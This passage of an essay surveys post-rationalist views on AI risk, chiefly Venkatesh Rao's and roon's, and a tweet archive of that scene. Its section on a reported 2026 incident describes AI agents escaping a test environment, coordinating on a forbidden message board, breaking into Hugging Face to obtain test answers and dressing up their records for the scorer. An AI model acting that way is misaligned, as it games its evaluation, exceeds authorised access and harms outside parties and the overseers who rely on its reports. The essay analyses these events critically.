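These examples show that other companies could keep up by 2024, but not that they would have started so soon on their own. All three were competing after ChatGPT had shown how popular such systems could be, and OpenAI might not have existed without the warnings. xAI is an especially weak example because its founder, Musk, had helped start OpenAI after signing a letter about AI safety. But Google and Facebook already had plenty of money, data and computing power, and good commercial reasons to build better AI. It seems most likely that the alarm influenced who led the race and brought it forward somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

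The LessWrong writer also doubts that the alignment community had as much power as Ngo thinks. If winning a fight over safety takes half of a company's staff and only 5% care enough, a protest will fail and recruiting more people makes more sense. Ngo thinks one of the community's continuing mistakes is trying to get the US government to take AGI much more seriously. The writer disagrees, because this may be one of the few ways to restrain companies that the community can't influence from inside.

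Ngo also complains that people who plan for AI safety take an American race with China for granted, so they hardly consider whether the two countries might trust each other to be sensible. The reply on LessWrong is that the United States and the Soviet Union went through an arms race and the Cuban missile crisis before they agreed on a treaty in 1963. This is a good reason not to count on trust, though the two countries did sign the treaty.

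### Lower estimates

Some people have become less pessimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety research job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. Neither has any known connection with TPOT, so their cases don't show how common this attitude is there.

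Garriga-Alonso resigned because he thought the problem was largely under control, though his resignation could look like burnout to someone who knew only that he had quit. Alterman, by contrast, fell ill and has given no sign of sharing that view. Dalrymple's new estimate of the chance of extinction, 5–8%, is much lower than his old one but still not low, and it overlaps with the bottom of Emmett Shear's range.

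Landau-Taylor isn't very worried about AGI either, but for a different reason. He thinks nobody has a sound argument for when it will arrive, so he sees no reason to expect it soon. One LessWrong reader objected that asteroid defences are worth building even when nobody knows that an asteroid will hit within the next year. Landau-Taylor's uncertainty also means he can't rule out AGI arriving soon.

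He returned to the subject in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), where he describes a century of popular fears that technology was about to destroy civilisation, from bombers and nuclear fallout to overpopulation and global warming. He thinks people wait about 20 or 30 years for an apocalypse and then gradually lose interest, mostly because vivid predictions keep failing and seldom because anyone has refuted the central argument. He accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits, so by his reasoning, public boredom with AI doom wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

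Some of Chapman's examples are also less reassuring than they seem. In the 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers destroyed large parts of several cities, the sort of outcome Chapman means by a moderate apocalypse. Pollution became less frightening partly because wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, and the smog would have remained if people had only grown tired of hearing about it.

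If Landau-Taylor's estimate of 20 or 30 years is roughly right, rationalists and the general public should lose interest at different times. Yudkowsky was writing on Overcoming Bias by 2006, so his earliest readers there have now been hearing about AI risk for about 20 years, but most people had probably never thought about it before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. This might help explain why some veterans wanted to step back just as polls found that most Americans were worried. The estimate is only a guess from a handful of historical cases, and it doesn't fit Alterman, who burned out in less than ten years.

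## Venkatesh Rao's rejection of superintelligence fears

Venkatesh Rao never feared superintelligence. He started the blog Ribbonfarm around 2007, about when Overcoming Bias began, and the two blogs shared many readers. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) recalls that Scott Alexander once drew a map of the rationalists' surroundings and put Ribbonfarm in a corner labeled "postrationalist". People who had outgrown rationalism, or were curious about things it left out, began to move there. Rao is still friends with many rationalists, though he suspects they regard him as a "clown in a postrat box".

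Rao thinks AI is dangerous only in the ways other technologies are. In essays since 2021, he has offered a different account of what AI does for people and argued that "superintelligence" doesn't describe anything.

### AI as borrowed age

In *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, an essay from May 2021, Rao suggests thinking about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. Someone who reads his essay gets the conclusions he drew from years of reading, but not the experience itself. Computers can get round this limit because a company can train a model on the raw records of far more experience than anyone could live through. The training takes enormous computers, but the finished model may run on a phone. Rao calls what the user gains "Artificial Time".

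His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013 despite being 21 years younger. Carlsen had grown up with strong chess programs, and commentators thought he played a little like one, pressing on in positions where human players would traditionally have given up. Rao says Carlsen was in a sense the older player, perhaps 200 years old, because he had absorbed some of the programs' experience. By the same logic, a 46-year-old with a good writing assistant might write like a 1,046-year-old. Rao admits he made up the numbers for effect.

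In Rao's view, using AI is more like gaining years of experience than like facing a rival mind. A young doctor who can draw on the records of a million patients has in effect been practising for centuries, and it would be odd for her to feel threatened by her own experience. The comparison fits many everyday uses of AI quite well.

But Rao also writes that machines learn at the rate of decades a week, and that thousands of self-driving cars can pool what they learn. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, didn't need records of human games. Other people fear superintelligence partly because of advantages like these. Carlsen still chose the moves himself. If a program with a thousand years of experience can act without a person making the decisions, it may be a rival after all, and Rao's comparison with age doesn't rule that out.

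In a Twitter thread that links to the essay, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao compares belief in a coming superintelligence to alchemy. Chemistry split off from alchemy once people could think about reactions without hoping for gold or eternal life, and he is waiting for AI to split off from belief in superintelligence in the same way. He is glad that the believers inspired some talented people to build things at OpenAI and DeepMind, while Landau-Taylor criticizes them for it.

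### The argument of 2022

Rao made his fullest case in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), which starts by accepting many fears about AI. Armed robots might kill more efficiently than guns, a program might misread X-rays, and a bad software update might cause a pile-up. He also includes complaints about social media algorithms. He calls these "normal engineering risks", which may be hard to manage but aren't new in kind. He rejects only a special fear of AI, which he puts on a par with fear of ghosts or hell.

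He thinks the special fear comes from taking traits we see in ourselves and imagining machines with "super" versions of them. His list is sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He calls the habit "hyperanthropomorphic projection". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI deserves a special kind of fear only if a machine could have a superhuman version of one of these traits.
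2. The words for these traits describe something definite only in a being that has experience, so that there is something it is like to be that being.
3. To have such experience, a being must experience a world, which it can divide into itself and everything else.
4. Systems such as GPT-3 learn from text and pictures on the internet, which don't add up to a world.
5. There is therefore nothing it is like to be GPT-3, a "superintelligent" GPT-3 is as meaningless as a superintelligent shade of blue, and a special fear of it makes no sense.

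For the second premise, Rao borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao imagines replacing a salamander's neurons, one at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same work, and he can't think of a good reason why the salamander's experience would have to disappear. For the sake of argument, he grants that a computer might have as much experience as a salamander. He complains that people who fear AI skip the question of machine experience and go straight to how far machines will surpass us.

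Rao says people arrive at the idea of superintelligence by extrapolating from something they can measure. A program that looks further ahead than a person at Go seems more intelligent, so one that looked further still would seem superintelligent. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead. This is a good answer to anyone who mistakes a single number for intelligence. It is less effective against the usual meaning of superintelligence, which covers nearly every mental task, including ones a timetable can't do, such as planning another route when a road closes.

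The third and fourth premises rest on how babies develop. The psychologist William James described a baby's world as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Rao thinks babies learn to separate themselves from their surroundings because there is a real world around them with a stable structure. Things within reach have depth, distant mountains look almost flat, and the view changes in predictable ways when the baby moves. He considers the internet a junk heap by comparison, and thinks a model could get at best something like a dream from it.

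Rao may be right about the experience, but he underrates how much information about the world text contains. Many people have described a glass falling off a table, and their descriptions agree because gravity is the same for all of them. A system that learns to predict such descriptions can learn a good deal about how glasses behave, whether or not it experiences anything.

The fourth premise is also dated. Rao allowed that there might be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the results of its moves in a small, orderly world. Many AI agents now learn partly in this way, from the results of their actions in software. By Rao's standard, they are closer than GPT-3 was to the kind of system he thought people could coherently fear.

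### Danger without experience

One LessWrong reader soon stopped reading *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* because it seemed to be about consciousness, which has very little to do with the fears that people describe on that site. This is the most important objection to Rao. A chess program can beat you whether or not it is conscious. The extinction argument likewise requires only a very capable system that pursues some goal, and the system's lack of an inner life wouldn't protect people who are in its way.

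Rao accepts part of this. He says that a thermostat has a simple intention, to keep the room at the temperature its owner chose, and that saying so is not nonsensical. He objects that worriers use the same word for a thermostat and for an inscrutable god. But many systems fall between the two. A program that rearranges flights, trains and hotels to get somebody to a funeral on time has a goal in the thermostat's sense, and needs far more skill to reach it. Engineers can keep making such programs more skilled without having to give them conscious experience.

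Another LessWrong reader asked Rao to suppose that researchers trained an AI in a robot body until it could plan, invent things and recover from setbacks as people do. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. The reader thought all three were wrong, the last because they expected that people would eventually run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies.

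Rao answered that any AI with full experience of a world would fall under normal risk management. Getting along with it would be like "aligning" with sharks, or with the virus that causes Covid. He didn't think more computing power would change this, because the hard part is finding one's way around a world.

This argument is better than the one about experience, because even a fast thinker has to wait for seeds to grow and for other people to decide. But it is a prediction about how capable AI will become, so evidence can count against it, and showing that "superintelligence" is a confused word can't settle it. The virus is also an awkward example for Rao, because it killed millions of people despite normal risk management, even though it has no experience or wishes.

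Rao's category of normal risks also includes nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. His argument is about what kind of danger AI poses and leaves open how large that danger is. Someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to kill everybody, provided they thought of AI as a dangerous technology like nuclear weapons rather than as a godlike superintelligence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

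On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the models broke in to get the answers to a test they were taking. The article calls this the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

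On 31 August, Rao published *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (2026), an essay about the incident, in his own newsletter. He wrote it with AI assistance, so it is hard to know how much of the wording is his. The essay takes its main facts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents used a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. METR's researchers relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, so the more colourful stories may be exaggerated.

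In James Thurber's story, Walter Mitty passes a hospital and imagines that he is a great surgeon. Rao thinks the agents did something similar. They read a paper about the test and inferred that the scoring software would check how they had found each answer. It didn't, but the theory spread, and agents put a lot of work into making their records look legitimate. In another case, an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm, but when a second agent posted "GO", the first one treated this as permission and went ahead.

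Rao concludes that the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. He thinks the danger comes from a system that misunderstands its situation and is capable enough to act on the misunderstanding.

That comes close to conceding the main LessWrong objection. Rao's explanation relies on capability and goal-directed behaviour, and it works equally well whether or not the agents experienced anything. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2022 claim that a system trained on the internet might be dangerous in the way a psychotic person with a brick is, since that comparison describes one person acting alone and this case involved 700 agents acting together.

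These agents didn't invent their own goal, but that gives Rao's view only limited support, because the extinction argument doesn't require a system to invent its goal. They had the ordinary goal of doing well on a test, and it led them to break into another company's computers.

In other respects the incident supports Rao's older view. The AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* interviews Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer. She blames OpenAI for sidelining basic practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident", which is very close to what Rao meant by a normal engineering risk. Klonick also thinks talk of rogue AI leads regulators towards the wrong fixes.

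By August, Rao no longer found this sort of explanation sufficient. He points out that ants lay their trails with ordinary chemicals, but nobody would call a trail a chemical spill. He proposes an experiment in which engineers fix all the security mistakes, then give many agents separate, difficult tasks and a safe way to share messages. If the agents organise themselves again, bad security will have explained "the escape but not the swarm".

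Rao finds the Walter Mitty habit in people as well. When an agent spends the last of its computing budget on an experiment that can help only later agents, an observer may report that it sacrificed itself for its comrades, and comradeship then seems to be part of the evidence. Rao also criticizes Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw the attack as exactly what rationalists had predicted. Rao says Mowshowitz partly excuses even the agents' mistake about the scoring software, because a well-designed test would have worked as they thought. A theory that gains support both when the agents are right and when they are wrong is difficult to test. The criticism is fair, but the idea of a normal engineering risk is also difficult to test if it covers even an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

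### Argument and mood

Rao had been using AI for much of his creative work since well before the attack. *Revenge of the Dilettantes*, his round-up from the end of 2025, describes how he had AI write the code for an online book of his tweets, selected from about 150,000, and how he started making art again. About thirty people in his book club read a dozen books, and the regulars used chatbots to explore the background. He writes that all his friends are "all-in" on turning themselves into AI-augmented "monsters", and he dismisses the "frantic humanists in cope mode", meaning critics who comfort themselves because they can't face what is happening.

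Rao is mostly expressing a mood here. Saying that critics are coping doesn't address their arguments, just as Valentine's trauma theory doesn't address the arguments of people who fear AI. Rao's targets here are people who dislike AI in writing and art, not people who fear extinction. The catastrophe he allows for in his plans is the AI bubble bursting. His circle's enthusiasm is weak evidence, since he says the fiction writers around a magazine he helps run were all "filtered for radical AI-positivity".

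Rao's ideas about minds affect how he works. He belongs to several study groups, because people keep one another on topic in a way that chatbots can't. He says most people care what other people think of them but not what an AI thinks, because they suspect that it doesn't see them as another person would.

Rao still bases his hopes for AI on arguments rather than on taste or trust. In 2022 he gave reasons that readers can reject one at a time, and in 2026 he proposed experiments that could produce evidence against him. Mood has more to do with his confidence than with his reasons. He thought we were about as likely to ever reach a special alignment problem as to discover that ghosts are real, but his argument could show at most that nobody had yet described the problem properly. He also wrote that he couldn't begin to empathise with people who have a special fear of AI, which may be why he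 spent so long refuting a belief about consciousness that many of them don't hold.

Rao now takes the rationalists more seriously, mainly because they have become powerful. He thinks they are good at lowering a probability from 80% to 60% but much worse at doubting the framework that produced the number. This should probably worry people who quote a p(doom). It should probably also worry Rao, because when he compares the chance of an alignment problem to the chance of ghosts, he is relying on his own theory of experience.

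In September 2026 he also supported a kind of slowing down in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". "Pacing" was a topical word because, as Noahpinion's *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement* explains, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed an open letter about building the option to slow progress towards AI that does AI research by itself. Rao's title addresses people who want AI to advance quickly, so it doesn't indicate that he had started to fear superintelligence. A month later, he compared "AI panic" to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism.

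Rao and Chapman both distrust the idea of AI as a mind, but Rao uses AI wherever he can and Chapman wants people to give most of it up. Chapman thinks unchecked power is dangerous no matter who or what holds it, so a machine's lack of a mind doesn't reassure him. Rao thinks only a mind could justify treating AI differently from other technology, and because he doesn't think AI has one, he sees no reason to hold back. He counts social media algorithms among normal engineering risks, while Chapman thinks they could bring down a society. The Hugging Face attack fits Chapman's view somewhat better, because the agents did harm by getting into badly protected computers, and whether they had minds made no difference. But the remedy was better security, which Chapman recommends and Rao would call ordinary engineering.

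## Roon's advice not to be anxious about AI timelines

Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, told people in early 2024 that worrying about when powerful AI would arrive was pointless. Rao is calm about superintelligence because he thinks the word doesn't describe anything, but Roon says he would be surprised if AI companies didn't build it.

Roon's tie to the scene is fairly clear. christineist's list of TPOT's shared references includes him. In *roon's Heroic Duty*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, he describes getting involved in post-rationalist Twitter, which he found funny because he had never called himself a rationalist. He liked the post-rationalists' talk of scientific results that nobody could reproduce, and their view that no formula reliably leads to truth or great work. He thinks he may once have considered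 himself an effective altruist, and he used to call himself a neoliberal, but he now sees little benefit in a label.

Roon's avatar is Carlos, the boy who makes bad jokes in the cartoon *The Magic School Bus*. Some of his tweets are vague, and he once wrote that people would always think these were about AGI "but they're about love", though his advice about timelines was plainly about both AGI and love.

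### The advice

In late February 2024, roon wrote that things were accelerating and that almost nothing needed to change course for AGI to happen. He called worrying about timelines "idle anxiety, outside your control." He said people should instead be anxious about "stupid mortal things", such as whether their parents hate them or their wife loves them. He added that he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman could drop dead and AGI would still happen, and that if he felt no control, nobody else should. Mowshowitz copied much of the argument that followed into *Read the Roon* to preserve it.

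Roon's first claim, that AGI is coming unless something changes, is a forecast. His claim that no individual can alter this is also factual. Psychologists could partly answer whether worry is wasted when you have no control, by finding out whether worriers get more done. But the question is also ethical, because people don't have feelings only to get things done. Aella's grieving in advance has no practical use, but neither does grief at a funeral, which few people would call a mistake. The claim that ordinary attachments matter more is entirely about ethics, and someone who expected AGI in 2090 could agree with it.

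Roon's own examples somewhat weaken his advice. He recommended worrying about whether your wife loves you, which a husband can influence but not control, since she may leave even if he is kind and attentive. Many of his critics thought they could influence AI in the same limited way.

### Whether anyone has control

Several replies disputed the factual part of Roon's advice. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, said that AGI requires many highly paid engineers and a working supply chain for some of the most complex hardware in existence. Simeon, another critic, thought that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable, that any one of them could affect the timeline, and that OpenAI was more than a year ahead of everyone else.

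Simeon and roon could both be right. Roon said that AGI would arrive eventually even if OpenAI lost half its staff, whereas Simeon was talking about when it would arrive. A year's delay wouldn't refute roon, but it might matter enormously if alignment researchers used the year well.

Tolga Bilge had a better reply because he accepted much of what roon said. He agreed that if OpenAI paused, a less responsible company would take its place, and concluded that governments should step in. A fishing captain may be right that keeping his boat in port is useless because other boats will catch the fish, but a quota that covers every boat can still save them. Roon wrongly inferred that because each person is helpless alone, everyone is helpless together.

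The same mistaken reasoning would rule out most political action. Aella's plan to get viewers to call their representatives depends on many people who each have a tiny influence, and any of them could truthfully say that their own call won't decide anything.

Mowshowitz agreed that worry does no good for people who aren't trying to gain some control over AI, and he thought most people shouldn't be trying. But he objected when roon extended this to everyone, and he suspected that roon himself could slow AGI down if he seriously tried.

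### Connor Leahy's reply

Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, thanked roon for describing the situation openly and added that people now had to do something about it. Roon then wrote that it was fine to watch "the dance of the gods" but not to fret about the outcome, and complained that political culture treats generalised anxiety as a civic duty. Scott Alexander joked in reply that there is only one God, and that He finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals gum up the plans of false gods.

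Leahy was much harsher. He wrote that these gods have power only because they trick people into doing their bidding, and that submitting is easier than admitting you could act. He also told a story about researchers at a leading AI organisation who became very depressed about alignment. They drove into the desert, took a lot of LSD and came back feeling less stressed, so they never had to confront their chief executive. Leahy asked readers to treat the story as fictional, so it isn't evidence of real events, but it shows how calm could be dangerous. The researchers relieved the distress that was their main reason to object without changing what caused it.

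How much Roon's advice matters depends on whom it calms. An AI company might lose an internal critic if one of its engineers stops worrying about AGI, but not if someone outside the industry does. Roon's tweet reached both groups, since he had hundreds of thousands of followers by Leahy's estimate. It may also have discouraged some of them from posting about their fears.

Roon worked on AI himself. Reassurance from an AI developer comforts people mostly because they assume developers have some control over what happens, but Roon's reason for not worrying was that developers had no control either. He also had a professional interest in believing that his work made no difference to whether AGI arrived.

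An interest like that is a reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. One participant, Christian Keil, pointed out that Leahy had explained why roon's outlook would be bad if it were wrong, but had never shown that it was wrong. Leahy agreed and said he had aimed at "the defense mechanism, not the object claim". Valentine's critics accused Valentine of doing something similar to people who fear AI.

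### Duty instead of worry

Roon told Leahy that his advice had been misunderstood. He said that Leahy and his students were obviously not powerless and should do what they could for their cause. He also said he wasn't part of "e/acc", the movement to speed AI up, and was repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win. His advice was meant for the majority of people, who he said have no more insight into whether AGI will cause ruin than into whether a gamma-ray burst will. This is a big retreat from saying that nobody else should feel any control. The narrower advice is sensible, and Mowshowitz didn't object to it.

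Roon also advised people to "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome". He thought even alignment researchers do better when they play with a problem than when neurosis drives them. He had found his own duty at OpenAI. He said that when planned releases had worried him, he contacted the company's leaders, and that "in each case I was wrong to worry". After the board removed Altman in 2023, he had reminded people that alignment research was vital.

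So roon had been acting as if he had some control. His record of needless worries is less comforting than he implied, because the models he had worried about were much weaker than today's. A release can turn out harmless because the model is safe or because it isn't yet capable of much harm.

Leahy replied that a person can justify anything by calling it a duty, and compared roon's attitude to "just following orders". Roon answered on 7 March that nobody can act well while constantly asking whether to act. He said a founder doesn't reconsider the company every minute, and a husband doesn't reconsider his marriage whenever another woman walks past. He cited Arjuna, the warrior in the *Bhagavad Gita* who has to fight, and Robert Oppenheimer, who in roon's view would have let the Germans get the atomic bomb first if he had dithered.

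Mowshowitz agreed about commitment but thought its strength should vary. In his view, people should stick with a spouse almost no matter what, but someone building AGI should be unusually ready to reconsider when important new information arrives. He also pointed out that the Germans never came close to a bomb. Oppenheimer is a good example of the risk in roon's approach. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason roon gives for the project, but the scientists carried on and tested the bomb in July.

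Roon's remarks about anxiety itself are more persuasive. He wrote that it used to make people store enough food for the winter, but that people now feel it about promotions and talking to girls, where it makes them less able to act. A LessWrong reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested that people also use anxiety to show off, since suffering over the latest news implies that your reactions matter to the fate of the world. This is probably true of some people. But anxiety can still lead to useful action, as when an engineer lies awake over a possible flaw and checks it in the morning.

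### A forecast below 1%

In the interview with Shapira, which The Cognitive Revolution republished on 28 December 2024, Roon said he didn't necessarily endorse everything in the thread with Leahy, and that he was young and his philosophy of life was still changing. A few months before the interview, he had written that "being afraid of existential risk from AI progress is prudent and advisable". He could consistently hold that view and still advise against anxiety about timelines, because fear of a catastrophe can lead to precautions, while worrying about whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2031 usually leads to nothing.

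Shapira asked Roon for his p(doom), defining doom as the loss of most of what is valuable in human life. Roon had avoided having one and predicted that he would regret any number within a week. He eventually said it was likely below 1% but certainly not zero. This excluded outcomes he considered bad but not total, such as a military dictatorship that runs on AI. He said he would "obviously" sign the well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, because he thought it incoherent to expect AI to change everything yet carry no such risk.

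If doom meant that everybody died, even a 0.5% chance would mean 40 million expected deaths, given that about eight billion people are alive. Roon's forecast therefore can't by itself justify being relaxed.

He gave three main reasons for the low figure. AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and he thinks they pick up human ideas of good behaviour from it ("alignment by default"). He expects many AIs to exist at once and to limit one another, much as trading firms exploit each other's mistakes. He also hopes the "good guys" will build powerful AI first and use it to fix security flaws before terrorists find them. He admitted that this last reason sounded like a cliché and called the overall plan delicate.

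Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thought the figure was much less well supported than roon's expectations about what AI would be able to do. He had used an early version of GPT-4 without safety measures and found it shockingly amoral, so good behaviour hadn't come by default in that model. He was also suspicious of any analysis that starts by deciding who the good guys are. Shapira objected that developers keep selecting systems for high test scores during training, so a capable enough system will do whatever raises its score, however human its personality seems.

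Roon conceded that developers who push hard enough on a task without guardrails will probably get a misaligned model. But he found the evidence so far encouraging. He recalled that when testers told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs, it misbehaved in only 1 or 2% of cases. He compared the experience to having a child whose exploits make you proud, though you wish you had more control over them.

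The attack on Hugging Face fits Shapira's worry better than roon's hopes. The models were trying to get test answers, and they came from a company that roon presumably counted among the good guys. The attack is weaker evidence against his idea that AIs will limit one another, because although hundreds of agents cooperated in it, he had in mind AIs with competing goals.

### Signing a letter about slowing down

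In the 2024 interview, roon said that pausing AI was neither possible nor desirable. He thought it was too late even if PauseAI had total influence over every company in the San Francisco area. He did want more transparency, shared monitoring, and perhaps agreements never to build certain weapons with AI. He thought these measures could fairly easily take a few percentage points off the doom scenarios, although he put the total chance of doom at under 1%. He said no international law was strong enough to stop AI progress worldwide unless some massively bad event changed what people were willing to consider.

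A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, roon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI companies' employees, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so people could sign without wanting a slowdown yet.

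akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the list of signatories, includes "Roon — Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI" among the real names. He had in fact signed with his own name, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". That joke doesn't explain why he signed, and it would be a guess to say that the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. He already favoured international coordination in 2024, and he had left room for stronger measures after a disaster.

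His signature is much harder to reconcile with the original tweet. If governments can develop ways to set the pace of AI, its timeline is not outside everyone's control. According to the statement, competitive pressure makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone. Bilge had told roon this in 2024, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem.

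Many of roon's colleagues at OpenAI also signed. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 350 signatures from the company's staff, about 3% of the people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, signed too. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that in September Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down. Roon probably signed for the same reasons as many of his colleagues, so his signature is poor evidence of a change among post-rationalists.

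Mowshowitz also quotes someone identified only as Nick, who did explain why he changed his mind. Nick used to think that slowing AI down was as pointless as slightly delaying a roller coaster, and that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have achieved nothing. He then saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thinks six extra months might determine the outcome. If he is right, control over the timeline has become more valuable since roon dismissed it.

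### Taste, trust and temperament

Roon's calm could rest on a forecast, on fatalism or on temperament. He sounded like a fatalist in the February tweet, but a fatalist would see no point in lobbying his bosses or signing petitions, as Roon has done. He has a forecast and gives reasons for it that evidence could undermine, so it would be unfair to call his hopefulness just vibes.

Roon's temperament still seems to have come before his reasons. He says he changed his politics a few times at college, and each time the underlying question was which view would bring faster and better technological progress. Shapira presented him with the argument that if people keep inventing powerful things, one of them will eventually be ruinous. Roon said he was "instinctually skeptical" and wasn't sure why, then suggested that people had avoided nuclear war through good sense as well as luck. That may be a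 good reason, but it deserves more scrutiny because he seems to have found it after reaching his conclusion.

His enthusiasm also has a lot to do with taste. He thinks he got into AI because of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which was so strange that Lee left the room to smoke. He finds rising GDP boring and wants AI to produce "works of excellence". One of his favourite tests of a new model is to ask for an epic about misaligned AI in the style of Milton and see whether the result moves him. These tastes explain why he would like AI to go well, but they aren't evidence that it will, since a misaligned model could also write a magnificent epic.

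Trust in particular people is a better basis for hope than taste, because others can check whether it is warranted. Roon trusts OpenAI's leaders partly because they reassured him in the past and nothing went wrong. Outsiders can ask whether the company discloses its accidents and follows basic security practices. Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of the Hugging Face attack suggests that at least some of this trust was misplaced.

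Vie McCoy, another OpenAI employee who signed the statement, is more exuberant. McCoy has no known connection with TPOT, but illustrates a hope based on an image of the future. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, McCoy imagines "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy that people share with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". It is hard to think of an event that would count against this hope, since one can imagine a beautiful future after almost any bad year. The enthusiasts around Rao have a more modest hope, about what AI does for their own writing and art, and they could be right about that even if they are wrong to feel safe.

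McCoy was hopeful about the distant future but cautious about the near future. In the same comment, McCoy accepted that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than expected, and supported pacing AI development but opposed stopping it permanently.

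## What archives of the scene's tweets show

Aella, Rao and roon have large audiences partly because they are unusual, so their opinions are a poor guide to what an ordinary TPOT regular thinks about AI risk. Nobody seems to have polled the scene about AI risk and published the results, or even published a count of how often its members mention it.

The closest thing to a survey of TPOT is the rationalists' 2023 survey of their own community, which included questions about neighbouring groups. Of the 533 people who answered the question about "TPOT/Vibecamp", 30 said they were members and 39 said "sorta". The survey also included questions about global catastrophes and about when AI would match human experts, so anyone with the individual answers could compare those 69 people with the rest. They would be an odd sample of the scene, though, because most respondents found the survey through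 LessWrong, which people who have left the rationalists may no longer read.

The scene's own tweets are a better source, and many of its members have made theirs available.

### The Community Archive

The Community Archive is an open database of Twitter histories that people in and near TPOT upload themselves. A programmer who posts as DefenderOfBasic had the idea in December 2023 and built a prototype in July 2024. Francisco Carvalho, who posts as xiq, then built the full version. To contribute, people ask X for their account's history, wait a day or two for the file and upload it. The archive takes their profile, tweets, likes and lists of followers and followed accounts, but not their direct messages.

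The Community Archive has grown quickly. In March 2025 it held 246 accounts, 5.5 million tweets and 11.0 million likes, according to alice (2026) in *Uncovering a Privacy Vulnerability in the Community Archive*. A later project to map the scene, anantham's *Twitter/X Data Exploration Tools*, had access to 6.9 million tweets and 12.3 million likes. By 2026 the archive had 12 million tweets from 334 contributors, according to xiq's *Epistemic Garden Index*. Some of the growth probably came from a browser extension that records tweets as its users see them. For a time, the extension also recorded tweets by people who had little to do with the scene.

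*The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a snapshot of 5,374,594 posts from 244 accounts. The researchers used software to sort the posts into 598 topics. AI was among the five most common, along with software development, politics, music and mental health. Talking about AI often does not necessarily mean worrying that it will kill people. The three sample AI posts in the paper are about education, an interesting session with ChatGPT, and something the writer had mistaken for AI.

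The researchers also listed 100 words that didn't appear in the posts before 2018 but were used by many people afterwards. The list includes "doomer", "yud" (a nickname for Yudkowsky), "roon" and "infohazards", along with "vibecamp" and "jhanas" (states of deep meditation). The words alone don't reveal anyone's opinion, since "doomer" can describe anyone gloomy about the future, and people who can't stand Yudkowsky also call him "yud".

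Counting keywords would be easy, because xiq has built a tool that plots how often contributors use a word, but interpreting the graph would take longer. Xiq's *We're submitting a paper about the Community Archive to top ML conferences!* gives the example of "psyop", which spiked for a few days when people were posting that one thing or another "is a psyop". Someone who saw only the graph might think the scene had become much more afraid of psychological warfare. A surge in "p(doom)" could also come from a posting fad rather than from greater worry about AI.

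Counting people would also be better than counting posts, because the most prolific fifth of contributors wrote 64% of the posts. A few people who tweeted about doom every day could outweigh a much larger number who never did. New words also tend to start in a well-connected core of contributors. This core, which includes eigenrobot, took up "solarpunk" about two years before the others did.

### Rich's map of gatherings

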